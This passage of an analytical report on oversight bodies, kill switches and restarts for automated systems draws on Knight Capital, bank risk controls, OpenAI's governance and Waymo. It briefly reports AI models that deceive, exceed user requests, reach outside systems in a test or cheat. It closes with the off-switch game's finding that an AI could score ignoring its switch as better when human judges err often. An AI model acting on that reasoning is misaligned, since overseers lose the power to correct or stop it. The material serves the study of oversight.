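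Redesign does not remove the need for overrides. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state monopoly whose rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they gained great power over the factories. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that people gain discretion wherever an algorithm leaves uncertainty, and that a system needs this discretion to absorb errors. The hospital should know who has this discretion on its wards, since a stricter scheduler may leave the remaining judgement to whoever enters the data.

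The hospital should train the scheduler only on overrides whose reasons somebody has checked. Of the 72 overrides each week, 48 keep in a patient who could have left. A scheduler trained on all the overrides would learn the doctors' mistakes along with their corrections. It would then disagree with the doctors less often, so the hospital would have fewer chances to notice those mistakes.

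## Oversight bodies: membership, independence and powers

An oversight body decides what the scheduler maximises and which wards it covers. A ward doctor can overrule the scheduler for one patient but cannot change either of these. In the invented hospital, the oversight body could be a committee of five that meets monthly, can also meet at a day's notice, and reports to the hospital's board.

The scheduler's owner, the executive accountable for it, should not have a vote on this committee, because the owner wants the scheduler to succeed and is the person most likely to ask for looser limits. An outside auditor reports whether the controls worked over a given period, but cannot order anyone to act on the findings. If the auditor also set the limits, the next audit would check the auditor's own work. Some groups look like oversight bodies but lack the authority, such as the advisory group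 that could not change how Ofqual applied its grading algorithm.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other large organisations divide checking work using the three lines model, described in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022). Operating staff serve customers and manage the risks of doing so. A separate risk and compliance function advises on rules and checks that staff follow them and use their discretion reasonably. Internal audit reports directly to the board and independently assesses management, including whether its objectives fit the board's directions.

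In the hospital, the operator and the ward doctors would be the first line, a patient safety department the second and the internal auditors the third. The oversight body would receive reports from all three lines and decide what to change.

Caetano and colleagues argue that this arrangement develops gaps when developers and software replace the front-line staff. Managers who are used to giving loose instructions now have to state objectives precisely, and developers may misunderstand the business. For example, a doctor may use "medically fit" to mean that treatment is over, while a developer may take it to mean that the patient can go home. Auditors usually ask staff why they made a decision, but there may be no record of why an automated system made one. In discussions with risk and compliance practitioners, Caetano and colleagues also found that organisations have an incentive to underestimate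 risks whenever the assessment leaves room for discretion.

In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which examined the conduct of banks after the financial crisis, concluded that the "three lines of defence" model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibilities had become blurred, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. The Institute of Internal Auditors revised the model in 2020, dropping "of defence" from its name and putting more emphasis on cooperation between the lines. Cooperation may help clarify responsibilities, but it does not give compliance officers more status. The model describes who checks whom, but an organisation still has to decide which of the checkers have the power to stop an activity.

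### Ten trading firms

Trading firms have used optimisers for longer than most organisations. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade by algorithm on their own account. It reports that many kept a detailed inventory recording each algorithm's intended behaviour, who owned it, who could operate it and in which markets. Some inventories left out who was approved to operate the algorithm.

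An outsider can compare what an algorithm does with a description of what it is meant to do. But at some firms compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge it, and some poorly understood the controls that block an order before it leaves the firm. In some cases the board was not told which algorithms the firm was putting into use, so it might not have known about an algorithm it had the power to stop.

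Other firms had practices that a hospital could copy. Many fully reviewed an algorithm before using it in a new market, even if it had run elsewhere for years. Most defined in writing which changes were material and so needed formal approval, and some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. At some firms, a senior manager had to approve every change, however small.

The FCA mostly reports its findings as applying to "some", "many" or "most" firms, and it did not compare trading losses or market disruption between well-governed and badly governed firms. The review therefore shows that these weaknesses exist even in a closely regulated industry, but not how much harm they do.

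### Effective challenge in US banks

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance that asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The guidance also asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people who had not built a model validate it, and have internal audit check that the process worked.

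In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase changed how it measured a trading unit's risk without much effective challenge. The unit had exceeded its risk limit, and the bank temporarily raised its bank-wide limit while it waited for the new measure. The bank's model reviewers then approved the measure, which cut the unit's reported risk by about half. They required repairs, but a US Senate inquiry later found that the unit did not complete them. The unit went on to lose about $6 billion. The new measure had much the same effect as a permanent increase in the limits, because it brought reported risk back below the old ones. An oversight body should therefore treat a change to the measure behind a limit as a change to the limit.

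In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that gives banks more freedom to match their effort to each model's risk. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, so it gives banks no specific standard for challenging an agent that can, for example, approve refunds.

### Why independence matters

Suppose three committee members each catch 60% of the scheduler's problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss a given problem is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so together they catch about 94%. If they all rely on one dashboard that shows only 60% of the problems, they all miss the same 40%, and together they catch only 60%.

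Most committees fall somewhere in between. Let v be the share of problems that show up on the dashboard, q the share that each member catches, and n the number of members. If members overlook things on the dashboard independently of one another, together they catch

v × [1 − (1 − q/v)ⁿ].

| Problems visible on the dashboard | One member catches | Three members catch | Ten members catch |
|---|---|---|---|
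| 100% | 60% | 94% | over 99% |
| 80% | 60% | 79% | 80% |
| 70% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An oversight body whose members all rely on the same dashboard will miss any problem the dashboard does not show, however many members it has. If the dashboard shows 60% of problems and one member already catches all of those, a second member who reads only the dashboard adds nothing. If the second member instead talks to patients' families and catches 30% of problems, regardless of whether they appear on the dashboard, the total rises to 72%. The hospital should therefore choose members partly for what they can learn from other sources.

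### Who sits on the body and what they see

Morgan and colleagues analyse hospital teams using categories from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, including who holds each position, how people enter and leave it, how the group combines its members' views, and what information each person has. An organisation has to settle the same matters for an oversight body.

The hospital's board should appoint the committee's members for fixed terms and pay them from a budget that the scheduler's owner does not control. Only the board should be able to remove a member early, and it should have to give a reason. No member's bonus should depend on the number of free beds. The committee needs both outside members, who have less to fear from the hospital's managers, and hospital staff, who know more about its wards.

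Technical members need enough rank to be heard. Morgan and colleagues cite a 2022 report on AI in the UK's National Health Service, which found that digital specialists were hard to keep, partly because their pay scale classed them as administrative or clerical staff. Few held senior positions. A data scientist at that grade might understand the scheduler better than anyone else on the committee and still hesitate to contradict the executive who runs it. Doctors are in a stronger position because they can refer to their licence and to a professional regulator outside the hospital when they refuse a manager's request.

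Members should receive the important figures without having to ask, because people rarely ask about problems they do not know exist. For the scheduler, these would include overrides, waivers, complaints, readmissions, software changes and the results of the nurse's calls to patients. The nurse should send those results straight to the committee, because if the owner's staff summarise them first, the committee depends on those staff to report their own failures. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released.

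### Advising, vetoing and deciding

An advisory body makes recommendations that others can reject. A body with a veto can block a proposal but cannot choose what happens instead. A body that decides can also impose a change nobody else has proposed, such as removing a ward from the scheduler's scope.

An oversight body's voting rule matters as much as its formal power. Suppose each of three members independently recognises 60% of bad proposals and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones.

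| Objections needed to block a proposal | Bad proposals blocked | Sound proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | 27% |
| Two | 65% | 3% |
| Three | 22% | 0.1% |

A committee that needs a majority to block a proposal therefore loses most of the benefit of its members' independence, unless the member who finds a problem can convince a colleague, which takes time and evidence. The hospital could let any one member hold a proposal for two weeks but require a majority to reject it permanently. About a quarter of sound proposals would then wait two weeks, a small loss for changes that will be in use for years.

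Because the committee can be wrong, the owner should be able to appeal to the hospital's board, in writing and with reasons. The existing limits should stay in force until the board answers, so that the owner does not gain from a slow appeal. A committee member who is outvoted on a safety question should also be able to go to the board, so that the warning does not stop at the committee. Australia's Robodebt programme went ahead even though officials had early warnings that it was unlawful.

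Formal power can also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. An oversight body that expects to use a drastic power needs the confidence of the people affected, or smaller powers it can use earlier.

### A named holder for each omitted value

The owner argues for keeping beds available at every meeting, but patient safety, fairness, legality and trust have no advocate unless the hospital appoints one. It could make a different committee member responsible for each value. For example, a consultant in elderly care could be responsible for safety, and a representative chosen by patients could be responsible for trust. Each of these members would get the relevant data, and could add items to the agenda and place a temporary hold on a change.

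Clinical teams already do something similar. Morgan and colleagues note that when specialists agree on a treatment together, each may remain legally liable for their own field, so a kidney specialist has a reason to speak up even when everyone else agrees. The holder's power to delay matters too, because without it others can ignore a concern, as some of the agents that Shen and colleagues tested did.

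One risk of named holders is deadlock. If four holders each independently object to 10% of sound proposals, at least one will object to 34% of them. With six holders, the figure is 47%. Deadlock also keeps the current arrangement in place, which may be harmful. A scheduler that recommends unsafe discharges will go on doing so while the committee argues about how to repair it. Holders should therefore have to base an objection on evidence and on the value they hold, and the board should settle any dispute by a fixed date. If the dispute concerns harm that is already happening, the system should meanwhile run in a narrower form, for instance without the ward whose records are missing.

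The opposite danger is capture, where a body comes to serve the people it is supposed to check. A hospital lawyer who needs the owner's support for promotion may stop raising legal doubts, and a patient representative whom the owner picked may not have had doubts in the first place. Capture can also happen without bad intentions, because members who hear the operator's explanations every month may start to take them for granted. Fixed terms help, as does having different groups choose different members, but a committee whose membership changes too often will lose the knowledge it needs to challenge anyone.

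Making one person responsible for safety may lead everyone else to stop thinking about it. The firewalls between departments that de Graaf describes have a similar drawback. Putting the people responsible for safety and for other concerns on one committee reduces the problem, since each has to hear the others' evidence before voting.

### Reserved decisions

Reserved decisions are those that nobody below the oversight body may take. The table shows four for the hospital.

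| Decision | Who may propose it | What the committee should see first |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the objective | The owner or any member | The cases in which the old and new objectives give different results |
| Loosening a limit permanently | The owner | How many sound and unsafe discharges the limit has held back |
| Extending use to new cases | The owner | A supervised trial on those cases |
| Restarting after a stop | The operator | The cause of the stop and evidence of the repair |

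Narrowing the scheduler's scope should be easier than widening it, so the operator should be able to narrow it at once and tell the committee afterwards. The senior doctor who approves waivers can also decide on a single waiver for one patient, but a waiver that is requested repeatedly amounts to a permanent change, so the committee should decide on it.

Changing the objective needs the most care because it can affect every case, including those that trigger no limit. Suppose the owner wants the scheduler to give more weight to free beds. The operator runs the old and new versions on the same week's patients, and the new one lists 1,060 patients for discharge instead of 1,000. Doctors examine the records of the additional 60, telephone their families and find that nine could not have gone home safely.

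Of the 60 additional patients the new version would select for discharge, nine (15%) would be unsafe to discharge, although the overall unsafe share rises only from 4.0% to 4.6%. At the figures used earlier, 60 beds for one night are worth £18,000, and nine unsafe discharges cause £45,000 of harm. Even if ward doctors caught 60% of the nine, the remaining harm would be about £18,000 and the beds freed would be worth only £16,400, so the committee should reject the new version.

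The operator should compare each new version with the one the committee last approved, not with the previous week's. Otherwise a series of small changes, each too minor to need approval, could add up to a large one, as the additions to Zillow's offers did. The committee also has to define the objective broadly, so that redefining a "freed bed" or editing an AI agent's instructions counts as changing it. In Vaid's experiments, adding one sentence about what the system would accept made single agents far more likely to cheat.

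### OpenAI's arrangements

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models, divides responsibility for safeguards among three groups. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The advisory group therefore has no veto, and its members work for the leaders they advise.

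OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, also covers how its rules are changed. The advisory group, several named officers and the executive leadership may propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the board committee "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The document does not specify whether the committee can refuse a change. Outsiders can object once a change is published, but the new rule may have been in force for up to a month by then.

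In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also reserves the right to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and assess whether it would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but the leaders judging whether they were met would also be losing customers to the competitor, so a veto for an independent committee would be most valuable here.

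In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. She also said it would go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back.

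Ray attributes the decision to OpenAI as a company. Under the 2025 framework, the leadership would have had the final say, perhaps on the advisory group's recommendation. But OpenAI was rewriting that framework at the time, and it is unclear whether it applied to this case. The standard is just as hard to identify. The Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into tiers by their capabilities, such as reliably evading detection, and sets no maximum for how often a model may deceive people in ordinary use. An outsider therefore cannot check how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether the next model had to pass the same test.

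The decision still counts in favour of OpenAI's process, because the company shelved the Astra model despite having described it as state of the art in software engineering, science and other fields. It had also accepted a setback in August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a security test. The company estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

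### Criticism from staff and former staff

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI disputes this, saying that the team still exists and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle separate risks.

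Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. Leike left in 2024 to join a competitor, Anthropic, so he knows OpenAI well but has not seen its recent decisions from the inside. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI had dissolved two earlier safety teams, including Leike's.

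There are good reasons to divide the work. A central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, and risk analysts who sit with the engineers learn more about the models. But a model that is slightly worrying in three areas may look acceptable to each of three specialists, so somebody has to see all their findings together. At OpenAI that person appears to be Jain, which makes the arrangement depend heavily on one executive's judgement and standing.

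The Next Web proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. Six weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it the same day. OpenAI did poorly on openness by that test, although the process had stopped the release.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control, which resemble the three lines with an outside auditor added. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports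 that the companies set dates for these layers in December, and lists SpaceX instead of xAI as the sixth company.

| Layer in the accord | Closest counterpart | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment | Operating staff | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Risk and compliance, or internal audit | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
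| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | Oversight body | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The best feature of this design is that the committee would receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, so it need not rely on what the chief executive passes on. It must also make sure that the company fixes the problems they find. Mascellino does not mention a power to block a release. Without one, the committee could learn of a fault and be unable to stop the model from going on sale.

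The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards, so a company with low standards could receive a clean report. Outsiders could judge such a report only if the company published the standards along with it.

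### Do oversight bodies change outcomes?

Some of the best evidence on independent oversight comes from banking. In a 2013 paper, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as the status of the chief risk officer. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. Cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and lend carefully, so the officers may not have caused the whole difference. Bad loans hurt the bank itself, whereas a hospital committee has to protect patients from harm that may never appear in the hospital's accounts, so its members may get less support.

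The evidence on bodies that oversee optimisers comes mostly from single cases. OpenAI shelved a model, but nobody can observe what it would have done after release, and the leadership might have shelved it without an advisory group. No study cited here compares similar organisations with and without an oversight body, or compares bodies that can only advise with those that can decide.

An oversight body's approval record can also mislead. Suppose one in ten proposals to a hospital committee is bad, and the committee blocks 60% of the bad ones and none of the sound ones. It has a 29% chance of approving 20 proposals in a row, so a run of that length does not show that it approves everything. The chance of 50 approvals in a row is under 5%, so after a run that long the hospital should start to worry that the committee is approving everything. Even then, the system's owner may have learned what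 the committee rejects and stopped proposing it, in which case the committee is working well.

The hospital can learn more by recording each proposal as the owner first submitted it, the changes members asked for, the vote and any later reversal by the board. It can also test the committee, as it tests its doctors, by having the operator submit a proposal with a serious flaw, such as a trial that left out every patient who lives alone. The chair would know about the test and could withdraw the proposal if the other members voted to approve it.

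## Stopping and restarting a whole system

The hospital's oversight committee can meet at a day's notice, which is soon enough for a scheduler whose mistakes add up over weeks. But in 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. An organisation needs a way to stop a failure like that without calling a meeting.

When a doctor overrides the scheduler to keep one patient in hospital, the scheduler continues to list others for discharge. A stop suspends the scheduler or one of its functions. This prevents further harm but does not bring back patients who have already gone home.

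### Degrees of stop

| Degree | Example in the hospital | What keeps working | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | The software refuses to release one patient's discharge | Everything else | The next action may have the same fault |
| Withdraw one function | The scheduler lists nobody from one ward | The scheduler on other wards | The fault may also exist elsewhere |
| Slow down | The scheduler lists half as many patients a day | All functions, at a lower volume | Harm continues at a lower rate |
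| Halt everything | Doctors use the ward round and a printed list | Only the fallback | The hospital loses the sound recommendations too |

Blocking one action is close to an override, but it puts no other decision in the action's place.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes a way to slow AI agents down automatically. It borrows the error budget, which is the amount of failure an organisation will accept over a period, from engineers who run large online services. As agents use up the budget by making bad decisions, they lose some of their freedom to act alone. The paper describes this use of error budgets as new, so the method has little track record.

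The hospital could base an error budget on the nurse's weekly calls to 50 discharged patients. Suppose the calls normally reveal eight unsafe discharges every four weeks. The hospital halves the scheduler's daily list if the four-week count reaches 12 and halts the scheduler if it reaches 16. Chance alone would trigger the halving in about one four-week period in nine, and a halt in fewer than one in 100. If unsafe discharges doubled, the count would reach 12 in nearly nine periods out of ten and 16 in just over half. Halving the list can have a lower threshold because doing it unnecessarily does less harm than an unnecessary halt.

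### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders to buy or sell shares into smaller orders and sent those to the markets. It accounted for about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, traces the failure back nine years.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped sending orders when the customer had the full amount.
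2. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the software. Nobody tested Power Peg again, and it could no longer tell when an order was complete.
3. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.
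4. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30.
5. When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders for each customer however many shares it had already traded.
6. Staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and further orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

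Knight stopped sending orders about 45 minutes after the opening. By then it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its trades also moved prices, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%.

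Removing the new code was understandable, since the latest change often causes a fault. But orders were still arriving with the flag, and only the new code kept them from activating Power Peg on those seven servers. If staff had disconnected the router before looking for the cause, a wrong guess would have done no further damage.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

| What Knight had | Why it did not help | What could have worked |
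|---|---|---|
| 97 e-mails about the error | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them | An alert to a named person before the market opened |
| A $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades | No automatic control enforced it | Software that blocked new orders once the account passed the limit |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It raised no alarm, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy | An alarm, with each limit shown beside the position |
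| Technicians trying to repair the router | They had no guidance on when to disconnect it | A written rule to disconnect first |

Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held trades from several sources. The unwanted purchases and sales eventually came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. At an even pace, the account would have passed that limit in about one second.

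For certain strategies of one trading group, Knight's software already halted trading automatically when losses passed a limit. But when Knight reviewed its controls in 2011, staff mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

Knight agreed to the settlement without admitting or denying the findings. The 97 e-mails that mattered are also easy to pick out in hindsight from the others the staff received. The lack of an automatic limit is a more serious fault, because a limit would have worked even if nobody had understood what was going wrong.

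### When a stop has to be automatic

The harm a fault does before it is stopped is roughly the rate at which it causes harm multiplied by the time people take to notice it, decide and act. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while trading. At that rate, it would have lost about $50 million if a person had stopped the router after five minutes, and less than $2 million if a control had acted within ten seconds. These figures are rough because the final loss also depended on how Knight got rid of the shares.

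By comparison, the scheduler's 40 unsafe recommendations a week would cause about £1,200 of harm an hour even if doctors caught none of them. The hospital can accept that harm while a person spends an hour deciding whether to stop the scheduler. A system needs an automatic stop when it would do more harm than the organisation can bear in the time a person needs to decide.

Automatic stops can be set off by false alarms. Suppose a trading firm's software checks for trouble every second of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, which is 23,400 checks. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the firm can expect about six false stops a year. Staff who get tired of these stops may raise the threshold or switch the control off.

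A trigger will cause fewer false alarms if it detects something that should never happen in normal use. The SEC gives the example of comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it. A router should never buy a million shares for a customer who asked for a thousand, so this check could halt trading within moments and rarely do so by mistake. Similarly, the hospital could halt its scheduler if the scheduler listed a patient who had already left, or more patients for a ward than it has beds.

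### What the trading rules require

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, already applied to Knight. As the SEC described it in 2013, brokers with direct market access must have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset credit and capital limits. They must describe the controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply.

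Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the fault had already cost the firm, so it probably gave Knight little extra reason to want better controls.

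The EU regulation RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, is more specific. According to *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, Article 12 requires trading firms to maintain an effective kill switch that can immediately withdraw their unexecuted orders. RTS 6 also requires firms to test their algorithms under extreme but plausible market conditions.

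A switch that only cancelled unexecuted orders would not have been enough for Knight. The router was producing nearly 1,500 trades a second and would have sent new orders to replace the cancelled ones. The firm would also have had to block new orders, as some UK firms do at the gateway where orders leave their systems. Even then, Knight would still have had to dispose of the shares it had already traded.

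The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the operator switches off the scheduler at noon but the transport company still has the morning's bookings, patients will keep leaving all afternoon. To stop the whole system, the operator also has to cancel those bookings, or at least hold them until a doctor has looked at each patient.

### Fallback and the harm a stop can do

Whether stopping a system is worthwhile depends on what replaces it. In an ordinary week, the scheduler and the doctors who review its list cost the hospital £114,400: £80,000 for the 16 unsafe discharges they miss, £14,400 for needless nights and £20,000 for the doctors' time. Suppose that, without the scheduler, ward rounds would keep 400 patients in a night too long each week and send eight home unsafely. With the same £20,000 for doctors' time, that would cost £180,000 a week. Stopping a scheduler that is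 working normally would therefore cost the hospital an extra £65,600 a week.

If the scheduler makes u unsafe recommendations out of 1,000, and the doctors catch the same share of errors as before, the weekly cost of running it is

£35,000 + £1,985u.

This exceeds £180,000 when u is above 73, so the hospital should stop the scheduler if it makes more than 73 unsafe recommendations a week. Now suppose staff have had no practice with the printed list, and 700 patients wait an extra night instead of 400. The fallback then costs £270,000, and the hospital would have to tolerate up to 118 unsafe recommendations a week before stopping the scheduler made sense.

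The figure of £300 a night may understate the harm of a poor fallback, because it covers only one patient who occupies a bed too long. When hundreds do so in the same week, a critically ill person may not get a bed.

A sudden stop can also leave work half done. A driverless car that switched off on a freeway would endanger the people behind it, so it has to pull over first. If a hospital's system stops mid-discharge, a patient may already have given up her bed and be waiting in the discharge lounge without her evening medicines. For each function, the organisation should decide in advance whether to finish, reverse or hold the cases in progress.

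### Who may stop the system

A nurse or a porter may notice a fault before the operator does, so the hospital could let anyone on the wards stop the scheduler for four hours while the operator investigates. Stopping the scheduler costs £65,600 a week, or about £390 an hour, so an unnecessary four-hour stop would cost about £1,600. If a real fault would cause five additional unsafe discharges in that time, stopping the scheduler would prevent £25,000 of harm. The stop is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 6%.

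As with overrides, many worthwhile stops will turn out to have been unnecessary, and people who expect a reprimand for an unnecessary stop will wait until it is too late. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if the team cannot fix the problem quickly. This works only if workers expect to be thanked for pulling the cord.

Telukunta and colleagues mention two practices that could help. One is the blameless postmortem, in which staff study why something failed without looking for a person to punish. The other is a channel, proposed by the management theorist Stafford Beer, that takes severe warnings directly to the accountable person so that nobody in between can soften them.

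Some people might misuse the power to stop the system. A doctor who dislikes the scheduler could halt it every morning, and the ward round would become the normal way of working without anyone deciding that it should. The hospital can require the operator's agreement to extend a stop beyond four hours, and it can send the oversight body a list of stops and the reasons for them.

### Drills

Charles Russell Speechlys advises trading firms to run and document kill-switch drills. Engineers who run online services go further and deliberately introduce faults to confirm that their safeguards work. In the hospital, the operator could halt the scheduler on an ordinary morning and record how long the last list takes to disappear, whether any transport still arrives, and how many patients the ward round discharges. At about £1,600 for four hours, a monthly drill would cost roughly £19,000 a year and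 would pay for itself if it prevented four unsafe discharges.

A drill can cause an accident too. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to produce automated price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It did not examine more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and ten months later one of them did.

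### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stopped only part of its service in November 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended its freeway rides everywhere the same day.

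Waymo stopped only its freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, and kept its taxis running on city streets (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It also continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. The partial stop preserved most of the service, and the tests could provide evidence about whether a repair works.

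A partial stop is safe only if the fault does little harm in the functions that remain. City streets also have construction zones, though cars pass them more slowly. Some trips that would have used a freeway will now take longer routes among pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo said its recent encounters with freeway construction zones involved no injuries or collisions, so the DMV acted on a risk to road workers before anyone was hurt.

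Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California in 2026. Similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV found the pattern had persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. Whoever judged the cars ready to return evidently accepted a repair that did not work.

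### Why restarting needs different approval

A mistaken restart brings the fault back, while a mistaken stop usually does limited harm that ends when the system restarts. As with waivers, a restart should therefore need approval from someone who does not gain from it. Waymo's ban will last until the company shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, so Waymo cannot decide alone that its repair is good enough.

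A quiet period after a restart is weak evidence that a fault has been fixed. The incidents in May and November were 171 days apart. Suppose a fault causes incidents at random, once every 171 days on average. Even without a repair, the chance of a month with no incident is about 84%. Waymo would need about 17 quiet months before the chance of such a run with the fault unrepaired fell below 5%. Direct tests are faster. For example, Waymo could drive cars through dozens of mock construction zones with a specialist ready to brake.

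Only the hospital's oversight committee may restart the scheduler, but if every false alarm kept it off until the committee met, people would hesitate to report their doubts. The committee could agree in advance to let the operator restart the scheduler after a false alarm, with a second signature from the patient safety department. If the operator finds a real fault or cannot explain what happened, the scheduler stays off until the committee decides whether to restart it.

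The hospital should also restart the scheduler gradually. After a week of relying on the ward round, hundreds of patients may be waiting to leave, and the scheduler could list them all on its first morning. Doctors would then have less time for each patient on the day they most need to check whether the repair worked. Starting with one ward and capping the daily list would avoid this.

### The off-switch game

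Unlike Knight's router, an AI agent that can plan ahead might predict that being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal, and act to prevent the shutdown. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell published the off-switch game, a model of when such a system would have a reason to leave its off switch working.

Suppose a system estimates that an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the people it serves and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to a person, who can either allow it or switch the system off.

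- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the judge allows the action only when it is good.

The system does better by deferring because the person knows something it does not. If the judge errs with probability e, in either direction, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

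0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This is greater than 2 only when e is below 0.4. If the judge is worse than that, the system would, by its own estimate, serve people better by ignoring the switch.

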